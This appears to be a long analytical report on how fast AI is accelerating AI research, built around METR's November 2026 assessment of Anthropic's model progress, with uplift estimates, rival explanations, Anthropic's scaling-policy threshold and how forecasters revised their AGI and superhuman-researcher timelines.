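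It is hard to call the evidence on uplift "solid". METR can test a new model on the same tasks as the last one and publish an interval, although its longest tasks now cause problems. Nobody has a comparable series for uplift. The trial that measured it properly used models from early 2025, the next one lost too many of its keenest participants, and the surveys that show the fastest growth asked different people and reported different averages. Kokotajlo's 2x is his judgment of this evidence. Lifland looked at the simple model's results before he chose his own uplift inputs, so his date from this method isn't fully independent of what he already expected.

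Trials will also get more expensive as AI improves. At an uplift of 20x, a job that takes a programmer an hour with AI takes half a working week without it, and METR would have to find people willing to spend that long. METR's survey report suggests asking managers instead of programmers, and repeating the survey with the same people. It also proposes asking workers what payment they would accept to give up AI for a month, and then taking it away from some of them. An AI company racing its rivals is unlikely to let its best engineers take part in that.

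## METR's November 2026 assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic

Trials and surveys measure how much AI helps individual people. Forecasters also need to know how much faster models are improving, and whether AI is the reason. METR investigated both questions inside Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

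### What METR saw, and what it could publish

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October, with a team equal to two and a half full-time people. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse the data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR passage that also lists Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up from AI and its forecasts for a future model.

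The most useful part may have been the benchmark scores of models that Anthropic had not released. A company can use a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it, so a trend based on public releases can miss recent progress. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR had the date each model became available to most employees, which puts released and unreleased models on one timeline. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

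METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse requests and redact anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that rival companies could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR could tell readers which conclusions depended on redacted evidence, but it admitted that they would have to rely on its judgment more than they should.

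Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of the company's scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the redactions made them harder to check. A committee of British MPs then asked about the redactions. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter of 4 December, White (2026) replied on Anthropic's behalf that it broadly agreed with METR but wouldn't hand over the unredacted report.

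Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to combine it. For now, outsiders can examine part of the benchmark analysis but have to take METR's overall judgment on trust. METR's record gives them some reason to do so. It had published the trial in which AI slowed programmers down, and it had criticised Anthropic's earlier evidence on automated research. According to Mowshowitz, the team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration.

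### How much faster?

The published analysis uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. These are METR's estimates of the pace since October 2025, compared with the pace before:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, including redacted evidence | About 2x (1.3x or 3x would not surprise it) |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
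| AECI, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4x |

At 1.9x its earlier rate, Anthropic made almost two years' worth of progress in one year. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) reads the later line on METR's graph as rising by about 29 points a year. The earlier rate would then be about 15 points a year.

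The 95% interval is too narrow for forecasting. Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The much wider range in the third row comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. If the hardest benchmarks are closer together in difficulty than the index assumes, recent models have made smaller gains than their scores imply, and most of the acceleration disappears. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so 1.1x is a real possibility on the benchmark evidence alone.

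According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case it has been catching up and 1.9x is too high. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Their scores would then be misleading, and 1.9x could still be about right for Anthropic. Which explanation is right matters less to someone forecasting the whole field, because a company catching up with its rivals can double its pace without the best available models improving twice as fast.

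A slow stretch before October 2025 would have a similar effect. If Anthropic's normal rate was 18 points a year and the previous year and a half was unusually slow, 29 points a year would be 1.6 times normal. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) lists this among METR's cautions, along with the possibility that newer models are overfitted to benchmarks.

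The finding also applies only to tasks with a clear specification and a result that someone can grade. Summaries often omitted this qualification. AP (2026), for example, summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

### A jump or a steeper slope?

Claude Mythos Preview scored so far above Anthropic's earlier models in April 2026 that it could have produced an apparent acceleration by itself. Mowshowitz concedes that, based on the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Including them also raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9x, from about 1.7x in an earlier Anthropic document.

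A rough calculation supports him. The slope rose from 15 points a year to 29, an increase of 14. Mythos scored 8 points more than Opus 4.6, and two months at the old rate would have added fewer than 3, so the step was 5 or 6 points. A step halfway through a year of evenly spaced scores can raise the slope of an ordinary fitted line by one and a half times its size, which is 8 or 9 points a year here. That explains more than half of the acceleration but leaves a slope about 1.4 times the old one.

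dprkay used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's graph in several ways and got somewhat higher figures. With a jump at Mythos and a new slope afterwards, the new slope was 1.63 times the old one. Starting the new line ten weeks after Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos, to allow time for the model to affect research, gave 1.69. dprkay's tentative conclusion is that the pace has now doubled, but was closer to 1.5x for much of 2026.

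These refits use very few models, and some of the trends they find can't hold for long. When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the remaining ones were improving by almost 35 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points of the Mythos line. At those rates, the weaker models would soon overtake the stronger ones. The smaller models may be catching up temporarily because Anthropic can train them on the outputs of Mythos. dprkay also thinks the whole pattern could be noise that happens to match what people already expected.

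### From faster researchers to faster progress

If AI doubles the pace of progress, it must speed up researchers by more than a factor of two, because research also needs chips. Greenblatt's formula, which Kwa quotes, expresses this as:

research speed = labour speed-up^0.55 × compute^0.45

The labour speed-up is the more demanding version of researcher uplift, which counts all of a person's work, including meetings. With compute unchanged, doubling research speed takes a labour speed-up of 2^(1 ÷ 0.55), or about 3.5x. Kwa's simplest estimate of the labour speed-up for spring 2026 was 2.8x, which gives a research speed of 1.77x.

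The same formula helps explain the low expectations some people had. In the spring, Greenblatt guessed that the labour speed-up at Anthropic was 1.55x, which corresponds to a research speed of 1.27x. Mowshowitz reports that he had expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. If METR is right about the pace and AI's share in it, Greenblatt's guess about labour was far too low, at least for the autumn.

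Buying more chips also speeds up research, but that gain doesn't count as acceleration due to AI. Kwa gives the example of a company whose compute grows eightfold in two years while its labour speed-up reaches 3.5x. Its research would be 5.1 times as fast, but AI would have contributed only a factor of two.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gets a much higher figure than 3.5x. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. Her calculation has three steps.

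Cotra starts from METR's measurement of the models' capability, not the speed of research. Capability depends on effective compute, which in Kwa's model for METR grows 13-fold a year, 2.6-fold from training compute and 5-fold from software. At double the pace, effective compute would grow 13 × 13, or 169-fold, a year. If training compute still grows 2.6-fold, software has to provide the other 65-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that requires software progress to be 2.6 times as fast as it is at 5-fold a year. Cotra puts this factor at 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

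Cotra next estimates how much faster researchers must work to produce that software progress. She assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, so the labour speed-up is the square of the software speed-up, or 4x to 9x. Using Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 would lower the result for a 2.6x software speed-up only modestly, from 6.7x to 5.7x. Her estimate differs from his 3.5x mostly because his formula doubles the speed of research, while she doubles total progress even though one of its two inputs is still growing at the old rate.

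Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A company that makes two years of discoveries in one also uses up two years' worth of the easier ideas. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute made up for this and kept progress steady. That growth is too slow for the faster pace, because the company still hires people and buys chips at about the same rate as before. AI therefore has to contribute more every month to keep the pace constant. Cotra thinks the labour speed-up may need to be about 10x after several months of this, though she calls that very uncertain.

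Here is the labour speed-up that each approach implies for different overall paces, with Kwa's growth rates and without Cotra's last step:

| Pace of progress | Greenblatt's formula applied directly | Cotra's first two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.6x | 2.2x |
| 1.4x | 1.8x | 2.7x |
| 1.9x | 3.2x | 5.9x |
| 2x | 3.5x | 6.7x |
| 3x | 7.4x | 17.5x |

Cotra's approach suits METR's finding better, because AECI scores rise with training compute as well as with better software. But the pace of research is so uncertain that the resulting estimate of the labour speed-up isn't very informative on its own. It runs from about 2x to almost 18x over the range of paces that wouldn't surprise METR. The table also attributes the whole acceleration to AI. If AI caused 80% of it, as METR guesses, then AI alone raised the pace to 1.8x, and the labour speed-up needed falls from 6.7x to 5.2x.

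Cotra's 10x is also hard to reconcile with Kwa's overall estimate of 2.5x, which was for coding agents alone in the second quarter of 2026. If both are right, the gain from AI (the speed-up minus 1) rose sixfold in about five months. Stronger internal models and help with work other than coding could explain some of that rise. A pace nearer 1.4x would remove most of the conflict.

### Twelve times faster, by emoji vote

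Cotra notes that her 10x is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, staff estimated how much faster the most capable internal model made their own work, and the average in October was about 12x. Brinsa writes that METR treated this as very loose evidence, and EconoTimes adds that METR believed staff had given their answers little thought.

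Taken literally, 12x is compatible with METR's estimate. Applying Cotra's first two steps to it in reverse gives an overall pace of 2.5x, which would fall further as ideas get harder to find. Greenblatt's formula gives a research speed of 3.9x. The polls therefore don't imply that Anthropic's models are improving twelve times as fast, and METR's much smaller number isn't enough reason to dismiss them.

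The agreement is still weak support for Cotra's estimate. If staff report twice their true gain, a reported 12x is really 6.5x, which would fit a doubled pace almost exactly before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. A true figure anywhere from 5x to 15x would probably have looked like agreement. Staff were also answering a different question. Cotra describes a 10x labour speed-up as every researcher doing all their thinking, reading and talking ten times as fast. Someone voting on Slack may be thinking of this week's coding tasks, some of which they would never have started without AI.

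One researcher said in an interview that trying out an idea used to take a day or two of programming, so some experiments never happened. With AI, people now test far more ideas, which improves the research as well as increasing the amount of code. But EconoTimes reports that METR said AI had not yet carried out any major, high-impact part of model training on its own, although staff described early signs of more independent work.

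### Is AI the cause?

METR guesses that AI is responsible for a majority, perhaps 80%, of the current acceleration. It had no decisive evidence for this, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. METR also thinks other factors probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025. As Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the current pace to AI, which makes the 80% the hardest of the published figures to check.

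One rival explanation is that Anthropic trained its models with more compute. METR had the company's figures for training compute, including separate ones for the different kinds of training, and said it was confident that faster scaling of training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. If training compute grew at the same rate before and after October 2025, it contributed equally to progress in both periods, so it can't explain the difference between them.

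dprkay at first took METR's statement to mean that compute hadn't caused a jump at Mythos either, then realised that it might refer only to the slope. Mythos may still have been one unusually large training run within a steady long-run trend. METR's statement also concerns training, so it doesn't rule out that extra compute for experiments contributed. Both Greenblatt's and Cotra's formulas treat that compute as an input to research.

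Hiring could also explain a faster pace of research. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned it, one as probably the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. But the staff was already growing steadily during the old trend, so hiring can explain a faster pace only if it sped up or if the new people were unusually good. A third researcher preferred a different non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

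The most specific alternative comes from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who responded to METR's report by separating the public ECI scores by company. The response appears in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread of short posts that began that year. By this account, the field's acceleration in 2024 was really an acceleration at OpenAI, which then overtook everyone else. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025. That break looks much the same, with the slope suddenly doubling and a roughly straight line before and after.

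OpenAI and Anthropic have each sped up once, by about 2x. If AI agents had doubled the pace on top of the earlier gain, one might expect the field to be moving at four times its original rate. nostalgebraist therefore asks why the speedup METR measured isn't just the result of large-scale training of reasoning models, which Anthropic began a year after OpenAI. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because agents weren't good enough then.

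This would also explain METR's 1.4x. Suppose OpenAI's models improved by 8 points a year before their break and 16 after it, while Anthropic's improved by 11 and then 22. Anthropic's own pace would have doubled, but when it took the lead, the pace of the best models in the field would have risen only from 16 to 22 points a year, or about 1.4 times, without any help from AI.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't answer the objection, because a company can expand reasoning training by giving it a larger share of a budget that grows at the same rate as before. METR had separate figures for each kind of training, so it could have seen such a shift, but outsiders can't tell whether it did. Anthropic's account also partly fits nostalgebraist's story. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* recounts that in April the company credited human research with the gains it could identify in Mythos.

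METR agrees with nostalgebraist that non-AI factors mattered a lot in late 2025, so their positions are closer than the headlines suggest. They disagree about why progress was still fast a year later. If nostalgebraist is right, the new slope should stay roughly constant until the gains from reasoning training run out. If AI is the main cause, the slope should keep rising as the models improve. A year of AECI scores isn't enough to tell which is right, and the few unreleased models whose scores seem to support a rising slope are the newest and noisiest points on the graph.

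Some of the evidence from OpenAI counts against nostalgebraist. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reasoning training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which companies teach models to reason. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

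So OpenAI, which had already sped up once with reasoning methods, seems to have sped up again in 2026 in a part of training where those methods can't be the direct cause. This is the second acceleration that nostalgebraist couldn't find in the ECI. AI may not be the cause, since larger training runs or better data could also lower the loss. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which may not be typical of other text, and a loss that falls seven times as fast doesn't mean capability is rising seven times as fast.

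Other OpenAI data suggest the opposite. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) examines the company's November figures on its own research. Researchers' use of AI had grown about tenfold since July and code per contributor had risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. OpenAI's models aren't far behind Anthropic's, so Grendel1209 argues that a large speed-up from AI at one company should be visible at the other.

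This is a fair objection to any estimate that starts from code. If chips limit how many experiments people can run, ten times as much AI use won't produce ten times as many results. The objection is weaker against METR's estimate, which is based on the scores of finished models. Researchers can also learn more from the same number of experiments if AI helps them choose better ones or catch bugs before an expensive run. The objection is also hard to reconcile with the Anthropic researcher's description of trying far more ideas, unless the two companies have different bottlenecks.

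METR also looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic. It found no obvious ones that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding as well. The finding matters to forecasters because a pace that keeps rising brings an AGI date forward much more than a pace that has doubled and stays there.

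### Anthropic's warning threshold

The difference between 1.8x and 2x has practical consequences for Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. By Cotra's summary, the company crosses it if progress is, or is about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly automated research rather than growth in compute or other inputs.

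Anthropic's statements moved closer to this threshold during 2026. In April it said the effect of AI was "well short of" a doubling. In its public risk report in August, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa writes that its central estimate was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

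METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the main assessment, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its review of the previous risk report in May, METR (2026) had complained that Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance that AI would substantially accelerate research well before it could automate it fully. By the autumn, METR believed that roughly this had happened.

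In the documents for its share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic already has. The policy's wording leaves some room for doubt, because it compares today's pace with the fastest sustained rate of the past, whereas METR compared it with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's research was slow in that period, the pace could have doubled by METR's measure but not by the policy's.

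## How forecasters combined the evidence in 2026, and their record

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Five days later, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier for the third time that year. The group explains each revision, so its posts show how forecasters turn several uncertain indicators into one date.

### Four forecasts in eleven months

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | What moved the date |
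|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | Coding uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The change in the last row is bigger than it looks, because a SAR is harder to build than an AC. In August, Kokotajlo gave a SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and he expected it sooner than anyone else in the group.

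Forecast dates had been moving later before 2026. *Introducing AI 2027*, posted in April 2025, reports that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion (a period of rapidly accelerating progress driven by AI doing AI research) slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing its scenario. By December his median for the AC alone was late 2029. The modellers said improving the model had changed their views more than new evidence had.

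In April 2026 the AI Futures Project relied mostly on evidence from METR. Besides the faster doubling time and Kokotajlo's lower threshold, it cited the popularity of coding agents such as Claude Code, which had reached an annualized revenue of $2.5 billion nine months after its release. The group also gave a little weight to AI company researchers' continued predictions that research would soon be automated, because an early AC would seem less likely if none of them expected one. The medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

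The same trend can lead two forecasters to revise their timelines in opposite directions, depending on what they expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. But he had thought a horizon of 8 hours by August 2025 was a real possibility, so he took the trend as evidence against the fastest scenarios. Eight months later, growth at a similar rate helped persuade Kokotajlo to move his date earlier.

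Three revisions in the same direction within a year are only a weak sign that a forecaster is updating poorly. A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way the next revision will go, but even if each revision was equally likely to go either way, all three would match a quarter of the time. Mowshowitz is harsher about the people who revised their dates in November. He thinks many of them were making up for earlier failures to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months.

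### The August mixture

In August the group stopped relying on time horizons alone. Each forecaster assigned weights to three methods, one based on time horizons, one on revenue and one on coding uplift. The model then mixed the methods' probability distributions in those proportions. Kokotajlo's weight on uplift was 49.9%, according to a reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's post.

A mixture takes a weighted average of the methods' probabilities, not of their dates. Suppose the uplift method gives a 60% chance of an AC by the end of 2027, and the other two methods give 50% and 30%. With weights of 50%, 25% and 25%, the mixture gives 50%. The mixture spreads out to cover all three methods when they disagree, but it is about as wide as each one alone when they agree, so agreement by itself doesn't make the forecast more confident.

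The forecasters then adjusted the model's output by judgment. Halstead thought its 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 was overconfident and cut it to 60%. Lifland made his dates later to allow for errors that nobody had found yet, and because a shortage of training data might slow progress. Lifland and colleagues published these final dates:

| Chance of an AC by this date | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
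|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | January 2027 | January 2027 | June 2027 |
| 50% | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
| 90% | April 2030 | January 2050 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters' early dates are within five months of each other, but their late dates are forty years apart. They all had the same model and evidence, so the difference comes from the inputs they chose and how much they distrusted the model.

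These medians are not precise to the month. The same reader noticed that Kokotajlo's median for a SAR was December 2028, a month after his median for TED-AI, even though an AI that matches the top experts at nearly everything should be able to do AI research.

### The November forecast

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times its historical level (80% of the extra 0.9 in the benchmark figure of 1.9x is 0.72). The *AI 2027* scenario doesn't reach that pace until about April 2027, so by this measure actual progress was five months ahead of the scenario.

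They then estimated when a SAR would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Date of SAR | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match 1.7x | February 2027 | METR's estimate of AI's contribution |
| Trend in research taste | July or September 2027 | The recent pace of progress |
| Trend in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | ECI scores and reported uplift |
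| Trend in automated research tasks | Late 2027 | Anthropic's own graph |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Sometime in 2027 | An assumption that better software alone can keep progress accelerating |
| Trend in labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Reports from staff |

The labour uplift method gives the latest date, although it is the most similar to the method the group trusted most in August. Lifland and his colleagues consider an exponential trend too conservative here, but they also think staff may exaggerate. Most trend methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, which would make their dates earlier.

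The AI Futures Model normally draws many sets of inputs and simulates the future for each one. For the filtered model, the forecasters kept only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. The median date at which those simulations reached a SAR was February 2027, three months after the post.

The filter produces such an early date partly because, in the median surviving simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That may be right for questions with checkable answers, but METR reported that AI had not yet carried out a major part of model training on its own. When the forecasters also required AI's contribution to have been only 1.2x in May, the predicted dates moved later, because growth was slower in the remaining simulations.

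### Other forecasters

In November, some other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, as AI speeds up research. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

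Forecasting sites and surveys give later dates. On 4 September, the median date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was February 2033, according to another reader's comment on the August update. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project cited a combined forecast from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting site, that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. The two figures use different sets of questions, so they don't show that forecasters became more sceptical. The September forecast also predates METR's assessment and may allow for a deliberate slowdown, which the AI Futures Project leaves out.

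The latest date comes from LEAP, a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). The median expert expects AGI by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The panel's definition of AGI is fairly close to a TED-AI. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) explains that the AI must outperform the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to score the prediction fairly.

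Part of the gap between 2050 and the late 2020s comes from the wording. LEAP asked when more than half its panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be well after someone builds it. The panel also answered in April and May. But neither the wording nor the timing could plausibly account for twenty years. The experts didn't have to base their answers on any particular indicator, so it is hard to say which trend they expect to break.

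*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives more specific reasons for a later date. Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier post but then grew less comfortable with them. He points out that METR studied only AI research. People who expect AGI late often accept that AI will automate AI research, but think progress will then stall for lack of data from other kinds of work. METR's findings at Anthropic don't contradict this view. This is a good objection to the group's 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, but it doesn't affect the forecast for a SAR.

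Another of his objections concerns compute for experiments, which METR hadn't ruled out as a cause of the acceleration. By Greenblatt's formula, twice the expected experiment compute would raise the overall pace of progress by 24% without any extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic probably did increase its experiment compute, because a company should give its researchers more chips when they become more productive.

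He also tests whether large estimates of the speed-up are believable. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. This fits a rule that a team must quadruple its staff to double its speed, which makes a sevenfold speed-up worth 49 times the staff. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their headcount or 30% of their team's compute. Tadepalli converts both answers to a speed-up of about 1.3x, which would raise the overall pace by only 10–12%.

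The comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI's baseline was an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than no AI. It asked what researchers would give up to use its best AI instead of GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 already made them 1.5 times as fast, the total speed-up would be nearly 2x. Still, for the total to reach 7x, GPT-5.2 alone would have to make researchers more than five times as fast, which is hard to believe.

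### How well AI 2027 has held up

*AI 2027* gave dates and numbers that can now be compared with what happened. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, newer data suggested 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70–90%.

In the scenario, AI takes over all coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would take 32 months, until December 2027. At 75% it would happen in August 2027, and at 90% in March. Lifland and Kokotajlo's adjusted estimate in February was mid-2028, later than these dates because they expected growth in compute and staff to slow.

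The predictions varied widely in accuracy, which a single percentage does not show. The scenario predicted that the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. METR's 80% time horizon was growing either slightly faster than predicted or only two-thirds as fast. The slower figure comes from a comparison with the graph the group originally published, which contained an error.

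The result also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58–66% by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and taking the median gave 84%. These figures all use the same February data, but they differ by about as much as the headline figure rose between February and August. The August grading also dropped some old predictions, including benchmark scores for mid-2025, where the scenario had done badly. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from changes in what the group counted.

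Even so, 75% is a good result for a scenario that was meant to be fast. *Introducing AI 2027* suggested thinking of it as faster than about 80% of the futures its authors considered possible, so it should usually turn out too fast. The authors' medians in April 2025 ranged from 2028 to the early 2030s.

The grading is harder to reconcile with the November forecast. In August the forecasters rated AI's contribution to software research as well behind the scenario, partly because they had lowered their estimate of its starting level. Less than three months later, they calculated from METR's estimate that AI's contribution to the overall pace was five months ahead of the scenario. The two measures aren't identical, but either AI's contribution grew very quickly in the autumn or at least one of the estimates is badly wrong.

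Lifland's experience suggests that correcting a model by instinct can make a forecast less accurate. His earlier model forecast a superhuman coder in December 2028, but he used 2030 as his own median because he expected the model to have unknown flaws. In August 2026 he was glad he had made that adjustment. By November he thought that even a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. If so, the model's date for a superhuman coder will have been closer than his own.

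### Who underestimated AI?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared a wider set of forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and Todd found that treating their six-month predictions as predictions for 6 to 18 months would have worked well.

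Both Todd and AI researchers greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. Todd put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026.

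Most forecasters also expected AI's 80% time horizon to reach 3 hours at the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and they passed $100 billion in July. Todd thinks his early forecasts were too low because he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the faster one since 2024, as he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last.

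This record supports taking exponential trends seriously, but it doesn't show that every AI forecast needs to be faster. Todd's median of $225 billion for frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026 now looks too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. Nobody has built an AC yet, so accurate forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue don't show whether anyone has chosen the right threshold for one.

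Forecasters also seem to do worse outside technology. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, went through Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, claim by claim. Its technical predictions, such as chatbots turning into agents, mostly held up, while most of its political and cultural ones failed. This matters little for a forecast that assumes nobody slows down, but a lot for predicting when AGI will actually arrive, since that may depend on what governments and companies decide.

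One wrong input can make a forecast fail even if the others are mostly right. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on "bio anchors", an earlier forecast that Cotra and Davidson worked on. They were close on company spending and the price of computing, but the model's figure for algorithmic improvement was 30% a year, based mainly on research about one image-recognition task, when the true rate was about 200%. Over five years, that is a 3.7-fold improvement instead of a 243-fold one.

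### What to conclude from a surprise

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November, and his version was the most aggressive. Either the model was too slow, or the 1.7x estimate is too high, or both. (A 4% event can also happen by luck.)

This example shows how a forecaster might weigh the possible explanations for METR's result. All the numbers except the 4% are invented. Before seeing METR's assessment, the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the model is about right and a 20% chance that it is much too slow. AI has a 4% chance of causing an acceleration this large by November if the model is about right, and a 40% chance if it is much too slow. METR would report a result like this 60% of the time if the acceleration is real, and 15% of the time if it isn't.

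To get the new probability of each case, multiply its earlier probability by the chance of METR's result in that case, then divide by the total for all four. If the model is right and the acceleration is real, for example, the product is 0.8 × 0.04 × 0.6, or 0.019. The four products add up to 0.200, so this case gets about 10%. The last column shows what happens if METR is more reliable and would report such a result only 5% of the time when the acceleration isn't real:

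| | Before | After | After, if METR is more reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right, acceleration real | 3% | 10% | 17% |
| Model right, estimate too high | 77% | 57% | 34% |
| Model too slow, acceleration real | 8% | 24% | 43% |
| Model too slow, estimate too high | 12% | 9% | 5% |

The chance that the acceleration is real rises from 11% to 34%, and the chance that the model is too slow rises from 20% to 33%. If METR is more reliable, they rise to 60% and 48%. The forecaster should trust both the model and the estimate less, but still expect AGI sooner than before. How much sooner depends heavily on METR's reliability, which outsiders can't judge well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence.

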